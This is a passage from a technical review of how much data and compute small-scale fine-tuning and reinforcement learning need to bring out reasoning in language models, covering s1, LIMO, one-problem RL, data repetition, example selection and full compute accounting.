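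The explanation is consistent with the results on both sides of the dispute. Yao and colleagues cite other groups' experiments in which longer training produced correct solutions that the base model had not produced. However, their mathematics covers only one token choice at a time, and a solution contains thousands. It also depends on the model still picking the best token occasionally throughout the narrowing stage.

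### A few decisions in every solution

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a solution the gain arises, rather than counting solved problems. On all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, they compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. At every step, both models were given the same unfinished solution. If their preferred next tokens agreed, the base model wrote the next token. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens, the software inserted the trained model's choice.

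The table gives scores as percentages. In the third and fourth rows, the solution also opens with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word.

| How the solution was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
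| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. The single word "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could therefore carry out most of a correct solution but failed to make the right choice at certain points. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 decisions in each.

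Simple rules could not imitate those decisions. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and inserting "Wait" after formulas cut the base model's score by more than half, even though the trained model often uses the word. Budget forcing helped s1, but s1 had already learned from a thousand traces what to do after "Wait".

With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model's advantage disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would predict. It solved 61.4% of the problems, the base model solved 61.6%, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues say that this does not establish that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning. The mixture is a third system that runs both models at every step, and 256 attempts cannot reveal everything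 a model can write. The result does weaken one inference from Yue and colleagues' work, because it suggests that a trained model may solve no more problems than its base when both get many attempts, and still have learned choices that would widen the base model's range.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

Much of the argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from its loose terms, such as "knowledge" and "format". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed to replace them with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, as

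$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

P is any program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length, including any examples, prompts or new parameters. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if it can call a pretrained model.

No method can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. Each contained a prompt, training examples with the code to fine-tune the model on them, or a small set of additional parameters. The researchers compressed the text using the model itself, so a token takes up one bit if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and less if it was more predictable. If s1K's traces needed about one bit per token, its 4.7 million tokens would take up roughly 600 kilobytes.

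Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

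The best scores sometimes came from much larger programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best result on GSM8K with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter, so the program in effect replaced the model. The figure is only an upper limit on the size needed, and a program that stored the training examples and repeated the training might well be much shorter.

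Post-training made the programs even shorter. The Olmo3-7B base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the Allen Institute's post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. That post-training included GSM8K training data, which explains some of the difference. The comparison is still relevant to s1 and LIMO because it suggests that a post-trained model may need much less additional information than a base model.

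The measure helps with two earlier disputes. Its definition includes the target score, so a few hundred bytes can be enough for 72% even if the last few points take gigabytes. This addresses critics who took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and who objected when larger datasets did better. In the second dispute, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counted as superficial only what a model can do after training its final layer alone, and found that GSM8K needed more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method gives neither short programs nor high scores, and that superficial changes need not be confined to one layer.

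The main weakness of this work for setting a limit on compute is that the researchers measure the length of the finished program but not the compute used to find it. A short prompt might take an enormous number of trials to find, and 600 kilobytes of reasoning traces might require a teacher model that uses a great deal of compute. The three main tasks (school mathematics, translation and following instructions) are also very different from the open-ended work of an agent.

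### An ability that appears once in a million attempts

The gap between the information needed to identify a solution and the compute needed to find it is widest when successes are very rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Identifying the successful attempt takes only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. In terms of information, the model already contains nearly all of the solution. Yet its pass@256 is about 0.03%, so the ability would appear absent in any ordinary test.

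"Latent" loses its meaning if it covers every ability a model could show given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But a million attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model, at 5,000 tokens each, would take only about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or some 220 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That is about 1/11,000 of the compute needed to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. Someone with a reliable automatic check could practically run this search for one important problem, but not for every question a user asks.

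In theory, reinforcement learning could make such a solution common. Li and Liu start from the standard result for training with a reward R and a KL penalty of weight β. The best possible trained model gives an answer y to a question x the probability

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

where p₀ is the starting model's probability. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, a correct answer becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to a wrong one. One in a million becomes about one in fifty. With β = 0.001, the value in the one-problem experiments, the penalty would hardly hold the model back at all.

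But the formula describes where training would ideally end, and actual training can reinforce a success only after the model produces one. In a run of about two million attempts, the number used in the one-problem experiments, the model would produce only about two successes.

The reason success is rare also matters. A solution might depend on 20 decisions in a row, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting them all right is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a program can check each decision as the model makes it, the model can retry each one until it succeeds, which takes about 40 tries in total. Or the solution might depend on a single idea that occurs to the model once in a million attempts. Checking the steps will not help then, but a written example containing the idea might.

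Li and Liu say that solutions requiring a long run of unlikely steps lie behind a "barrier", and that reaching them is closer to creating a capability than to eliciting one. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, but it shows why calling an ability latent means little without specifying how many attempts are allowed, how they are checked and what they cost. By that standard, one-problem training on Qwen is clearly elicitation. LIMO's gain on AIME is probably elicitation too for many of the problems, but the starting model's average score doesn't show how many problems that model never solved.

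### What pretraining has to supply

Some model families respond strongly to small amounts of training and others hardly at all. Shao and colleagues traced part of this difference to Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines more general habits: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired answer. It compares Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning and improved greatly, while Llama mostly lacked them and improved much less.

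Two models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone could not show that the habits were responsible. The researchers therefore trained Llama further on pretraining text that they had curated to contain these habits. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as it had improved Qwen. This is stronger evidence than LIMO's comparison of Qwen1.5 with Qwen2.5, because the experiment changed what one model had learned instead of comparing two models. But the result comes from one puzzle on which backtracking and checking are especially useful, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

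A theoretical study suggests why a weak starting model can fail to improve even when it has the necessary skills. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, treat a solution as a series of steps. At each one the model picks one of its existing skills, and only the final answer earns a reward. Whether training makes skill j more common at step s depends on the ratio

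$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ at step } s)}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{any other skill at step } s)}$$

If the right first step leads to a correct answer 2% of the time and the alternatives do so 1% of the time, the ratio is 2 and training reinforces the right step. But a weaker model may make so many later mistakes that the right first step leads to a correct answer only 0.5% of the time, while guessing by a shortcut is right 1% of the time. The ratio is then 0.5, and training teaches the model to avoid the right step.

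Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps if the right skills have a clear enough advantage at every step. Without that advantage, the number of updates can grow exponentially, or training can settle on a wrong method. Their model assumes that every individual skill is already present, so the proof applies to new combinations of skills and does not establish whether reinforcement learning adds a new one.

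The abilities that a thousand examples can bring out therefore depend heavily on what the developer put into the model beforehand. Adding worked reasoning to the pretraining data reduces the compute needed for later fine-tuning, and adding records of agents at work may do the same. The compute for that preparation counts toward the pretraining total, even though its effect becomes visible only after fine-tuning.

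## Where more data still wins

A thousand examples can bring out much of a model's existing ability, but a larger set might bring out more. LIMO's AIME score was still rising at 2,000 examples. Comparing small sets with large ones is harder than it looks because a set with few distinct examples may still involve a lot of training.

### Examples, passes and updates

Suppose a training set has N distinct examples. The researcher runs through the whole set E times, and the software changes the model's parameters once for every batch of B examples. The number of updates is then

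$$U = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

s1 made five passes over its thousand examples, and LIMO made 15 over its 800. The one-problem experiments had N = 1 but ran for 2,000 steps. The compute for SFT depends on N × E, the number of examples the model processes with repeats included, so cutting N saves compute only if E does not rise to make up for it.

Most comparisons of dataset size keep the number of passes fixed, so the larger set gets more updates as well as more examples, and either could explain a better score. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of updates instead. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) They drew nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples from the post-training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and trained for between 1 and 256 passes. With a batch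 size of one, 51,200 updates could be one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400.

All three models were base models with no instruction tuning. The table gives their average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 51,200 updates.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
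| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 passes over 400 examples as after one pass over 51,200. The comparison even slightly favoured the large set, because the team chose each model's learning rate for the single-pass run and kept it for all the others. But the Qwen models did best with more than 400 examples. Qwen3-8B peaked at 3,200 and Qwen3-4B at 6,400, and with 400 examples the 4B model scored less than half of its best.

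The gains levelled off at about the time the models had memorised the training set. After 16 passes, Olmo3-7B's top prediction for the next token matched the training text 98% of the time, and further passes added almost nothing. Its loss on held-out examples rose throughout, which is normally a sign to stop training. The model also lost less general knowledge with repetition than with fresh data, judging by MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

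Much of the benefit came from learning to finish. On average over the three tests, the single-pass Olmo model reached the end of only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, while the model with 32 passes finished 89%. A separate breakdown for GPQA shows how much this matters:

| Passes × examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
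| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but the finished answers were no more accurate than before. The single-pass model probably finished mainly the easier questions, so the flat last column may hide some improvement in reasoning. Even so, most of the gain on GPQA, like most of the gain from training on one problem, came from reducing rambling, which lowers a model's score regardless of its abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the repetition may elicit latent abilities more than it teaches new ones, but they leave the cause open.

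The result therefore shows that one pass is too few, but it is weak evidence that extra data is useless. Once a model has had enough passes, more examples can help even for the same number of updates. In a second experiment with 25,600 updates, 32 passes over 800 mathematics solutions gave an average score of 30.1%, while 16 passes over 1,600 gave 35.5%.

### Style saturates before reasoning does

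Earlier evidence that scale pays comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several facts combined. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

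Under this rule, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b). The rule can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The team then collected the wrong answers that Llama-3-8B gave after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. They had GPT-4o label each one for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

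Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that a judge can easily mistake style for ability. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand general examples and another on a thousand school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which response was better, it chose the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

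All of these runs used three passes, so counting repeats, the 100-example model trained on only 300 examples and the model given all of GSM8K trained on about 22,500. Given the repetition results, we can't conclude that new examples made the difference without a run that repeats the 100 examples many more times. The solutions were also short and the models are old, so the exact curve is less likely to carry over to long traces than the finding that models learn format first and reasoning later.

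### Which problems a thousand examples can reach

An average score doesn't show which problems a model has learned to solve. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyzed AIME 2024 question by question, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 and LIMO started from. They ran six models eight times on each question and used the results to sort the questions into four levels.

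| Level | Before fine-tuning | After about 1,000 R1 traces | With much more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | over 50% | solved | solved |
| Medium | about 10% | about 90% | solved |
| Hard | rarely solved | about 25% | levels off near 65% |
| Extremely hard | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |

The small-data effect is clearest in the improvement on the medium questions. Before fine-tuning, the model failed every attempt on half of them. To reach 90%, it needed at least about 500 traces in DeepSeek-R1's style, of ordinary length or longer. The branch of mathematics the traces came from hardly mattered. Training on short traces or on Gemini's traces gave worse results.

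This is somewhat circular, because s1.1 and LIMO were among the six models used to set the difficulty levels. A medium question is partly defined as one that a model can solve after training on a thousand examples. The researchers' own training runs are a fairer test, but with 30 questions split across four levels, each level has only a handful.

Accuracy on the hard questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset size, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Sun and colleagues trained on sets of 50 to 20,000 examples, then added results from two public OpenThoughts models that started from the same model and were trained on about 114,000 and a million examples. Accuracy leveled off at about 65%. Models that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, or that could run Python while reasoning, scored higher.

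Hard questions seem to need more data because they have more steps, and the chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each. One AIME question asks for the length of a line segment in a figure made from a triangle, its circumscribed circle and two tangents. The researchers split it into four smaller questions. LIMO answered these correctly in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts. The product of those rates is 19.1%, and LIMO solved the full question in one attempt out of eight. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, got 100% on the first three and 87.5% on the last, and solved the full question in six attempts out of eight. In another question, about a tetrahedron, nearly all the difficulty lay in one laborious volume calculation. LIMO got it right in none of its eight attempts, s1.1 in two and QwQ in all eight.

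Small improvements per step therefore compound. Over ten steps, improving accuracy on each step from 90% to 97% raises the chance of a correct solution from 35% to 74%. This fits another finding from the study, that models trained on small sets could solve about as many of the AIME questions as DeepSeek-R1 when given several attempts, but much less reliably. For the hard questions, a larger dataset seems mostly to improve reliability.

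All the models of early 2025 struggled with the extremely hard questions, which required an unusual idea or strong geometric intuition, and more fine-tuning data did not help.

The study's finding on selection also differs from s1's. On AIME 2024, s1's chosen thousand examples had beaten a random thousand by 13 points. Sun and colleagues found a difference of about one point between a random set and one they built to resemble the test. This may be because they used R1's traces and kept only those with correct answers, which left little for selection to improve. Their larger sets have the usual confound of more training, since they made five passes at every size. Training on 1,000 examples took about 156 updates, and training on 20,000 took 3,125.

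### The teacher is part of the dataset

The s1 paper's results include two models trained on much larger sets. One used 17,000 distilled examples and scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. The other, DeepSeek's distilled model, used 800,000 and scored 72.6%.

DeepSeek's model, trained on 800 times as much data, scored 22.6 points higher than s1 without "Wait". But DeepSeek's examples came from R1 and s1's from Gemini, and the switch to R1's traces in s1.1 suggests that the teacher alone could account for 6.7 of those points. The remaining 15.9 points are only about 1.3 standard errors on a 30-question test. They suggest that more data helped, which agrees with the curve for hard questions, but they are not conclusive on their own.

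The gain from more data also depends on the teacher, the model that writes the training examples, so a test with only a weak teacher can miss it. Kopiczko and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, write solutions to the same pool of mathematics problems and trained Olmo3-7B on each teacher's solutions. At 16 passes through the data, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one.

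A teacher's usefulness did not depend on correct answers. The same team split the 8B teacher's solutions into right and wrong ones and trained a model on each set, a comparison that s1 lacked. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, and the one trained on right solutions scored 37.3% and 23.4%. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have made up for their errors.

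The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Yu and colleagues cite work in which student models learned more from teachers that reasoned directly towards an answer than from stronger teachers whose reasoning kept branching off. This finding is in some tension with LIMO's scoring formula, which gave a quarter of its weight to words such as "perhaps" and "might".

### Five thousand examples against 89,000

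The best recent result for small sets also depends on the choice of teacher. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SFTProbe, a method for choosing good training questions before obtaining full solutions to them.

It starts by having the teacher write only the first 100 tokens of each solution, which usually restate the problem. It then shifts the student's parameters θ₀ in a random direction û and measures the student's loss on those tokens:

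$$d_j = \mathcal{L}_j^{100}(\theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\hat u)$$

The shift size, ε, is the point where the loss curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. The loss separates easy problems from hard ones best at that point, whereas the unshifted model's loss is a weak indicator of difficulty. The method drops the easier group from each source.

To select diverse examples, the method first trains the student briefly on a few examples to find the directions in which fine-tuning changes its parameters most. The teacher then extends each remaining solution to 1,000 tokens, and the method records the student's loss on it after shifting the parameters in each of these directions. Examples with similar losses would push the parameters in similar ways, so the method groups them and draws evenly from the groups. The teacher writes solutions in full only for the chosen examples.

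A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 5,000 examples chosen this way matched OpenThinker-7B, which trained on 89,000 filtered mathematics examples from OpenThoughts. With 7,500 examples, the student scored 2.5 points higher than OpenThinker-7B. In medicine, training on 1,000 examples came within 0.6 points of training on a curated set of 23,000.

It is unclear how much of this is due to selection, because Jin and colleagues also chose the teacher to suit the student. They had candidate teachers rephrase some problems and picked the one whose wording was most predictable to the student. For mathematics that was QwQ-32B, whereas the OpenThoughts solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. A run on 5,000 random questions with QwQ's solutions would show how much the selection added. The medical results suggest that selection may add only a modest amount. The chosen thousand closed 76% of the gap between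 a random thousand and the full set, which implies that the gap was only about 2.5 points.

More data also helped a little within the method. On physics olympiad problems, the student model's average score rose from 3.58 before training to 9.14 after 1,000 examples, 9.32 after 2,000 and 9.76 after 5,000. Nine-tenths of the gain came from the first 1,000 examples, and the increase from 2,000 to 5,000 is within the variation between runs.

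Yu and colleagues, in their survey of the field, also conclude that the structure and quality of traces matter more than their number. They cite one extreme case in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. They also warn that many findings of this kind are correlational, because longer traces, harder problems and different teachers tend to occur together. Developers still use large datasets. Olmo 3's recipe, for example, includes two passes over more than two million examples.

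### Size and difficulty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the mix of problems can matter more than their number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 problems of three kinds: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, finding structures in graphs, and tracking objects on a grid. Programs generated the problems and their answers. The researchers tested ten other models on the problems and called a problem easy if at least two-thirds solved it. The mixed sets had equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on a mixed test before training and after training on each number of problems.

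| Training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On a counting task, training on 100 mixed problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. Training on only 100 easy problems left the model worse than before. Its reward on held-out problems peaked at step 150, then collapsed as the updates became extremely large. This didn't happen with 100 mixed problems. At least on this task, harder and more varied problems can substitute for a larger set.

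Accuracy fell from 44.2% with 100 mixed counting problems to 35.5% with 500, but the drop may reflect too little training on each problem rather than harm from the extra data. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the model trained on each of the 500 problems a fifth as often as on each of the 100, and it was still improving when training stopped. The paper's text gives somewhat higher accuracies for these mixed runs, with the same drop at 500. With about 200 test questions and a single run per setting, a nine-point difference could also be chance.

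Hard problems did not help on the graph tasks because the model often could not finish them. Its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, and in roughly 60% to 70% of attempts the grading program found no usable answer. Attempts failed more often with mixed sets, which contained larger graphs. The model cannot learn from a hard problem if it runs out of tokens before it can earn a reward, and changing the dataset size will not fix that. Bauer and colleagues used one small model and artificial tasks, so their fivefold saving on the counting task cannot be used to predict what a larger model would need.

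### When a small set is enough

A few hundred to a few thousand examples are enough for SFT when the starting model can already do most of the steps and mainly has to learn to work at length and finish. The traces have to come from a teacher that suits the student, and the model has to see them enough times (about 8 to 32 passes for the models Kopiczko and colleagues tested). Under those conditions, extra examples make little difference on problems of medium difficulty but more on long problems, where one mistake ruins the answer.

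The number of fine-tuning examples can fall much further if extensive reinforcement learning follows. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on eight incorrect three-line sums and then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K. It solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when SFT used thousands of correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. Eight correct sums gave only 60.9%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The eight examples taught the model how to lay out an answer, and it learned the rest through reinforcement learning on all 7,473 training problems, with about 320,000 attempts.

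How much the intended use differs from the training problems also matters. LIMO's mathematics examples improved its science scores, but such transfer is not guaranteed. In Woodward, Gao and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), SFT on synthetic physics problems raised scores mainly on other problems of the same type, while gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to human-written problems.

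## What the training costs when every input is counted

The final training run on a thousand examples takes very little compute, but it relies on the earlier work of pretraining the model, training the teacher, generating and filtering the examples, and trying versions that did less well. Marginal compute is the compute used by one further training step on an existing model, and total compute adds everything that step relies on. For s1.1, the second version of s1, total compute is several hundred thousand times marginal compute.

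Developers publish only some of the figures needed, so most of these estimates rest on assumptions. Unless another rate is given, an H100-hour provides 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to 40% utilisation.

### The final run

s1's fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours, which Muennighoff and colleagues round to 7. That comes to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some three millionths of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for pretraining Qwen2.5-32B. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $14.

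Counting tokens gives a lower figure. Five passes over 4.7 million tokens make 23.5 million tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 18% utilisation instead of 40%, which is plausible for such a short run. A factor of two is negligible compared with pretraining compute, but it matters when comparing s1 with other small runs.

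Fine-tuning on all 59,000 questions took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as fine-tuning on the small curated set. Because both runs trained the same way, the compute for supervised fine-tuning fell almost in proportion to the data.

### Two million attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning on a single problem saves no compute. The cost depends on how many attempts the model makes, and the model made just as many attempts per step with one problem as with 1,209. For S steps with R attempts each, an average of T tokens per attempt and a model with N parameters,

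$$C \approx S \times R \times T \times (2N + 6N)$$

The 2N is for generating each token and the 6N is for training on it. With 2,000 steps of 1,024 attempts, the model makes 2.05 million attempts. If they average 1,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is two and a half times the higher estimate for s1, whose model is more than 20 times larger. The KL penalty increases this compute by about a quarter, because the starting model also processes every attempt.

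The average of 1,000 tokens per response is an assumption. Wang and colleagues limited each response to 3,072 tokens, which puts the maximum at 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In their plots, the average length rose sharply after about step 1,300 for the wind problem and step 1,700 for the circle problem. By the token count, the run would have used less compute than s1 only if the average response had been shorter than about 180 tokens, and a worked solution to the wind problem is probably longer than that.

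Training on one problem also took about as many steps as training on the full set, or more, to reach its best result. The average score peaked at step 1,540 with the wind problem and step 2,000 with the circle problem, compared with step 1,560 for the full set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "doesn't save (and maybe requires more) RL computation".

Finding the problem also took compute. Ranking the 1,209 candidates required a separate run of 500 steps, which adds a quarter of the compute of a full run. Much of that was avoidable, since the problem ranked last worked nearly as well as the one ranked first. Testing 14 problems separately could have taken up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP if every run had been full length. Choosing the best saved version of each model added more. With a version saved every 20 steps and six tests, a full run involved about 225,000 test responses, but these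 added only about 3% to the compute because the model did not learn from them.

### Writing and choosing the examples

To select a thousand examples, the s1 team had Gemini write solutions to all 59,029 questions. The reasoning traces averaged 3,600 tokens, or about 213 million tokens in total, and the team kept about 2% of the traces. Google does not publish Gemini's size, but at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, writing the traces took more compute than the 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of fine-tuning unless Gemini uses fewer than about 11 billion parameters per token.

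Two Qwen models then attempted each question that passed the quality stage, producing about 103,000 answers. Claude read each answer with its question and a reference solution, marked it, and explained the verdict.

The table combines these steps with the paper's other training runs. It assumes that Gemini and Claude each use 100 billion parameters per token, that the Qwen models' attempts averaged 1,000 tokens, and that Claude read and wrote 2,000 tokens for each answer it marked. The four comparison runs used a random set, a diverse set, the longest traces and truncated examples, and the table counts each run at 7 GPU-hours.

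| Step | Compute, in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final fine-tuning run | 1.0 |
| Gemini's traces for 59,029 questions | 4.3 |
| Attempts by the two Qwen models | 0.4 |
| Claude's marking | 4.1 |
| Four comparison runs on about 1,000 examples | 4.0 |
| Comparison run on all 59,000 examples | 56 |
| Total | 70 |

On these assumptions, producing s1 took about ten times the compute of its final run, and the experiments in the paper took about 70 times the compute of that run. The first ratio depends heavily on the guesses about Gemini and Claude. If each used only 20 billion parameters per token, preparing the data would still have taken about twice as much compute as the final run. The total leaves out any trial runs the paper doesn't describe. There were probably some, since the team set aside 90 AIME questions from 2022 and 2023 to test versions of s1 during development.

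Counting data selection and tests of alternatives, s1 used much more compute than its headline figure. The project was still small by the standards of AI development, since even 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP is only about one five-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model.

LIMO's selection was more demanding. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt them. Even with ten million problems and a single 500-token attempt at each, this stage would have taken 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then attempted each remaining problem 32 times. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem, or 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 2,125 problems that passed. Every 10,000 problems that failed would have added another 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

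By comparison, 15 passes over LIMO's 800 examples would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the examples also averaged 10,000 tokens. Selecting the problems therefore probably took at least five times as much compute as training on them.

In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues described reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive search for good ways of reasoning. They said their method, LIMO, uses resources efficiently because it constructs good solutions directly. But many of LIMO's candidate solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to write them through that kind of search, so LIMO used the results of the search instead of repeating it.

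Later work suggests that much of the computation used for selection is avoidable. Generating many full traces and discarding most of them, the usual procedure, often takes weeks, according to Jin and colleagues. With their method, SFTProbe, the teacher finishes only the selected solutions. For s1's pool, it would generate 100 tokens for every question, 1,000 for perhaps half of them, and full traces for the chosen thousand, for a total of about 40 million tokens instead of 213 million.

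Jin and colleagues report that their 5,000-example mathematics model used 53 times less compute than OpenThinker-7B, which trained on 89,000 examples. The smaller training set accounts for a factor of about 18, and the rest presumably comes from generating and filtering fewer traces. In medicine, training on their thousand examples took 7% as much compute as training on the full set of 23,000.

### Longer answers at every use

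Fine-tuning also increases the compute needed to run the model, because the model now writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. s1 averaged 6,984 tokens of reasoning on AIME 2024, 3,568 on GPQA and 3,268 on MATH500. If the starting model's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, each AIME question takes an extra 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. After about 26,000 such questions, which a popular service could receive in a day, the extra compute exceeds that of the final training run.

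Training choices can raise this cost further. Truncating the training examples probably made s1's trial run cheaper, but it almost tripled the length of the model's reasoning on AIME.

The extra tokens provide a gain that the starting model could not match just by answering more often. Muennighoff and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, a method called majority voting, but it still did not match s1. The comparison also shows why training compute alone is a poor measure of the compute an ability requires. A developer can use little compute in training and a lot on every answer, and much of the benefit of s1's 26-minute training run depends on the compute used to answer.

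### What reinforcement learning cost DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports the compute used for the training that s1 and LIMO were meant to avoid. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours.

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 101,000 |
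| Training R1 | 41,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
| Total | 147,000 |

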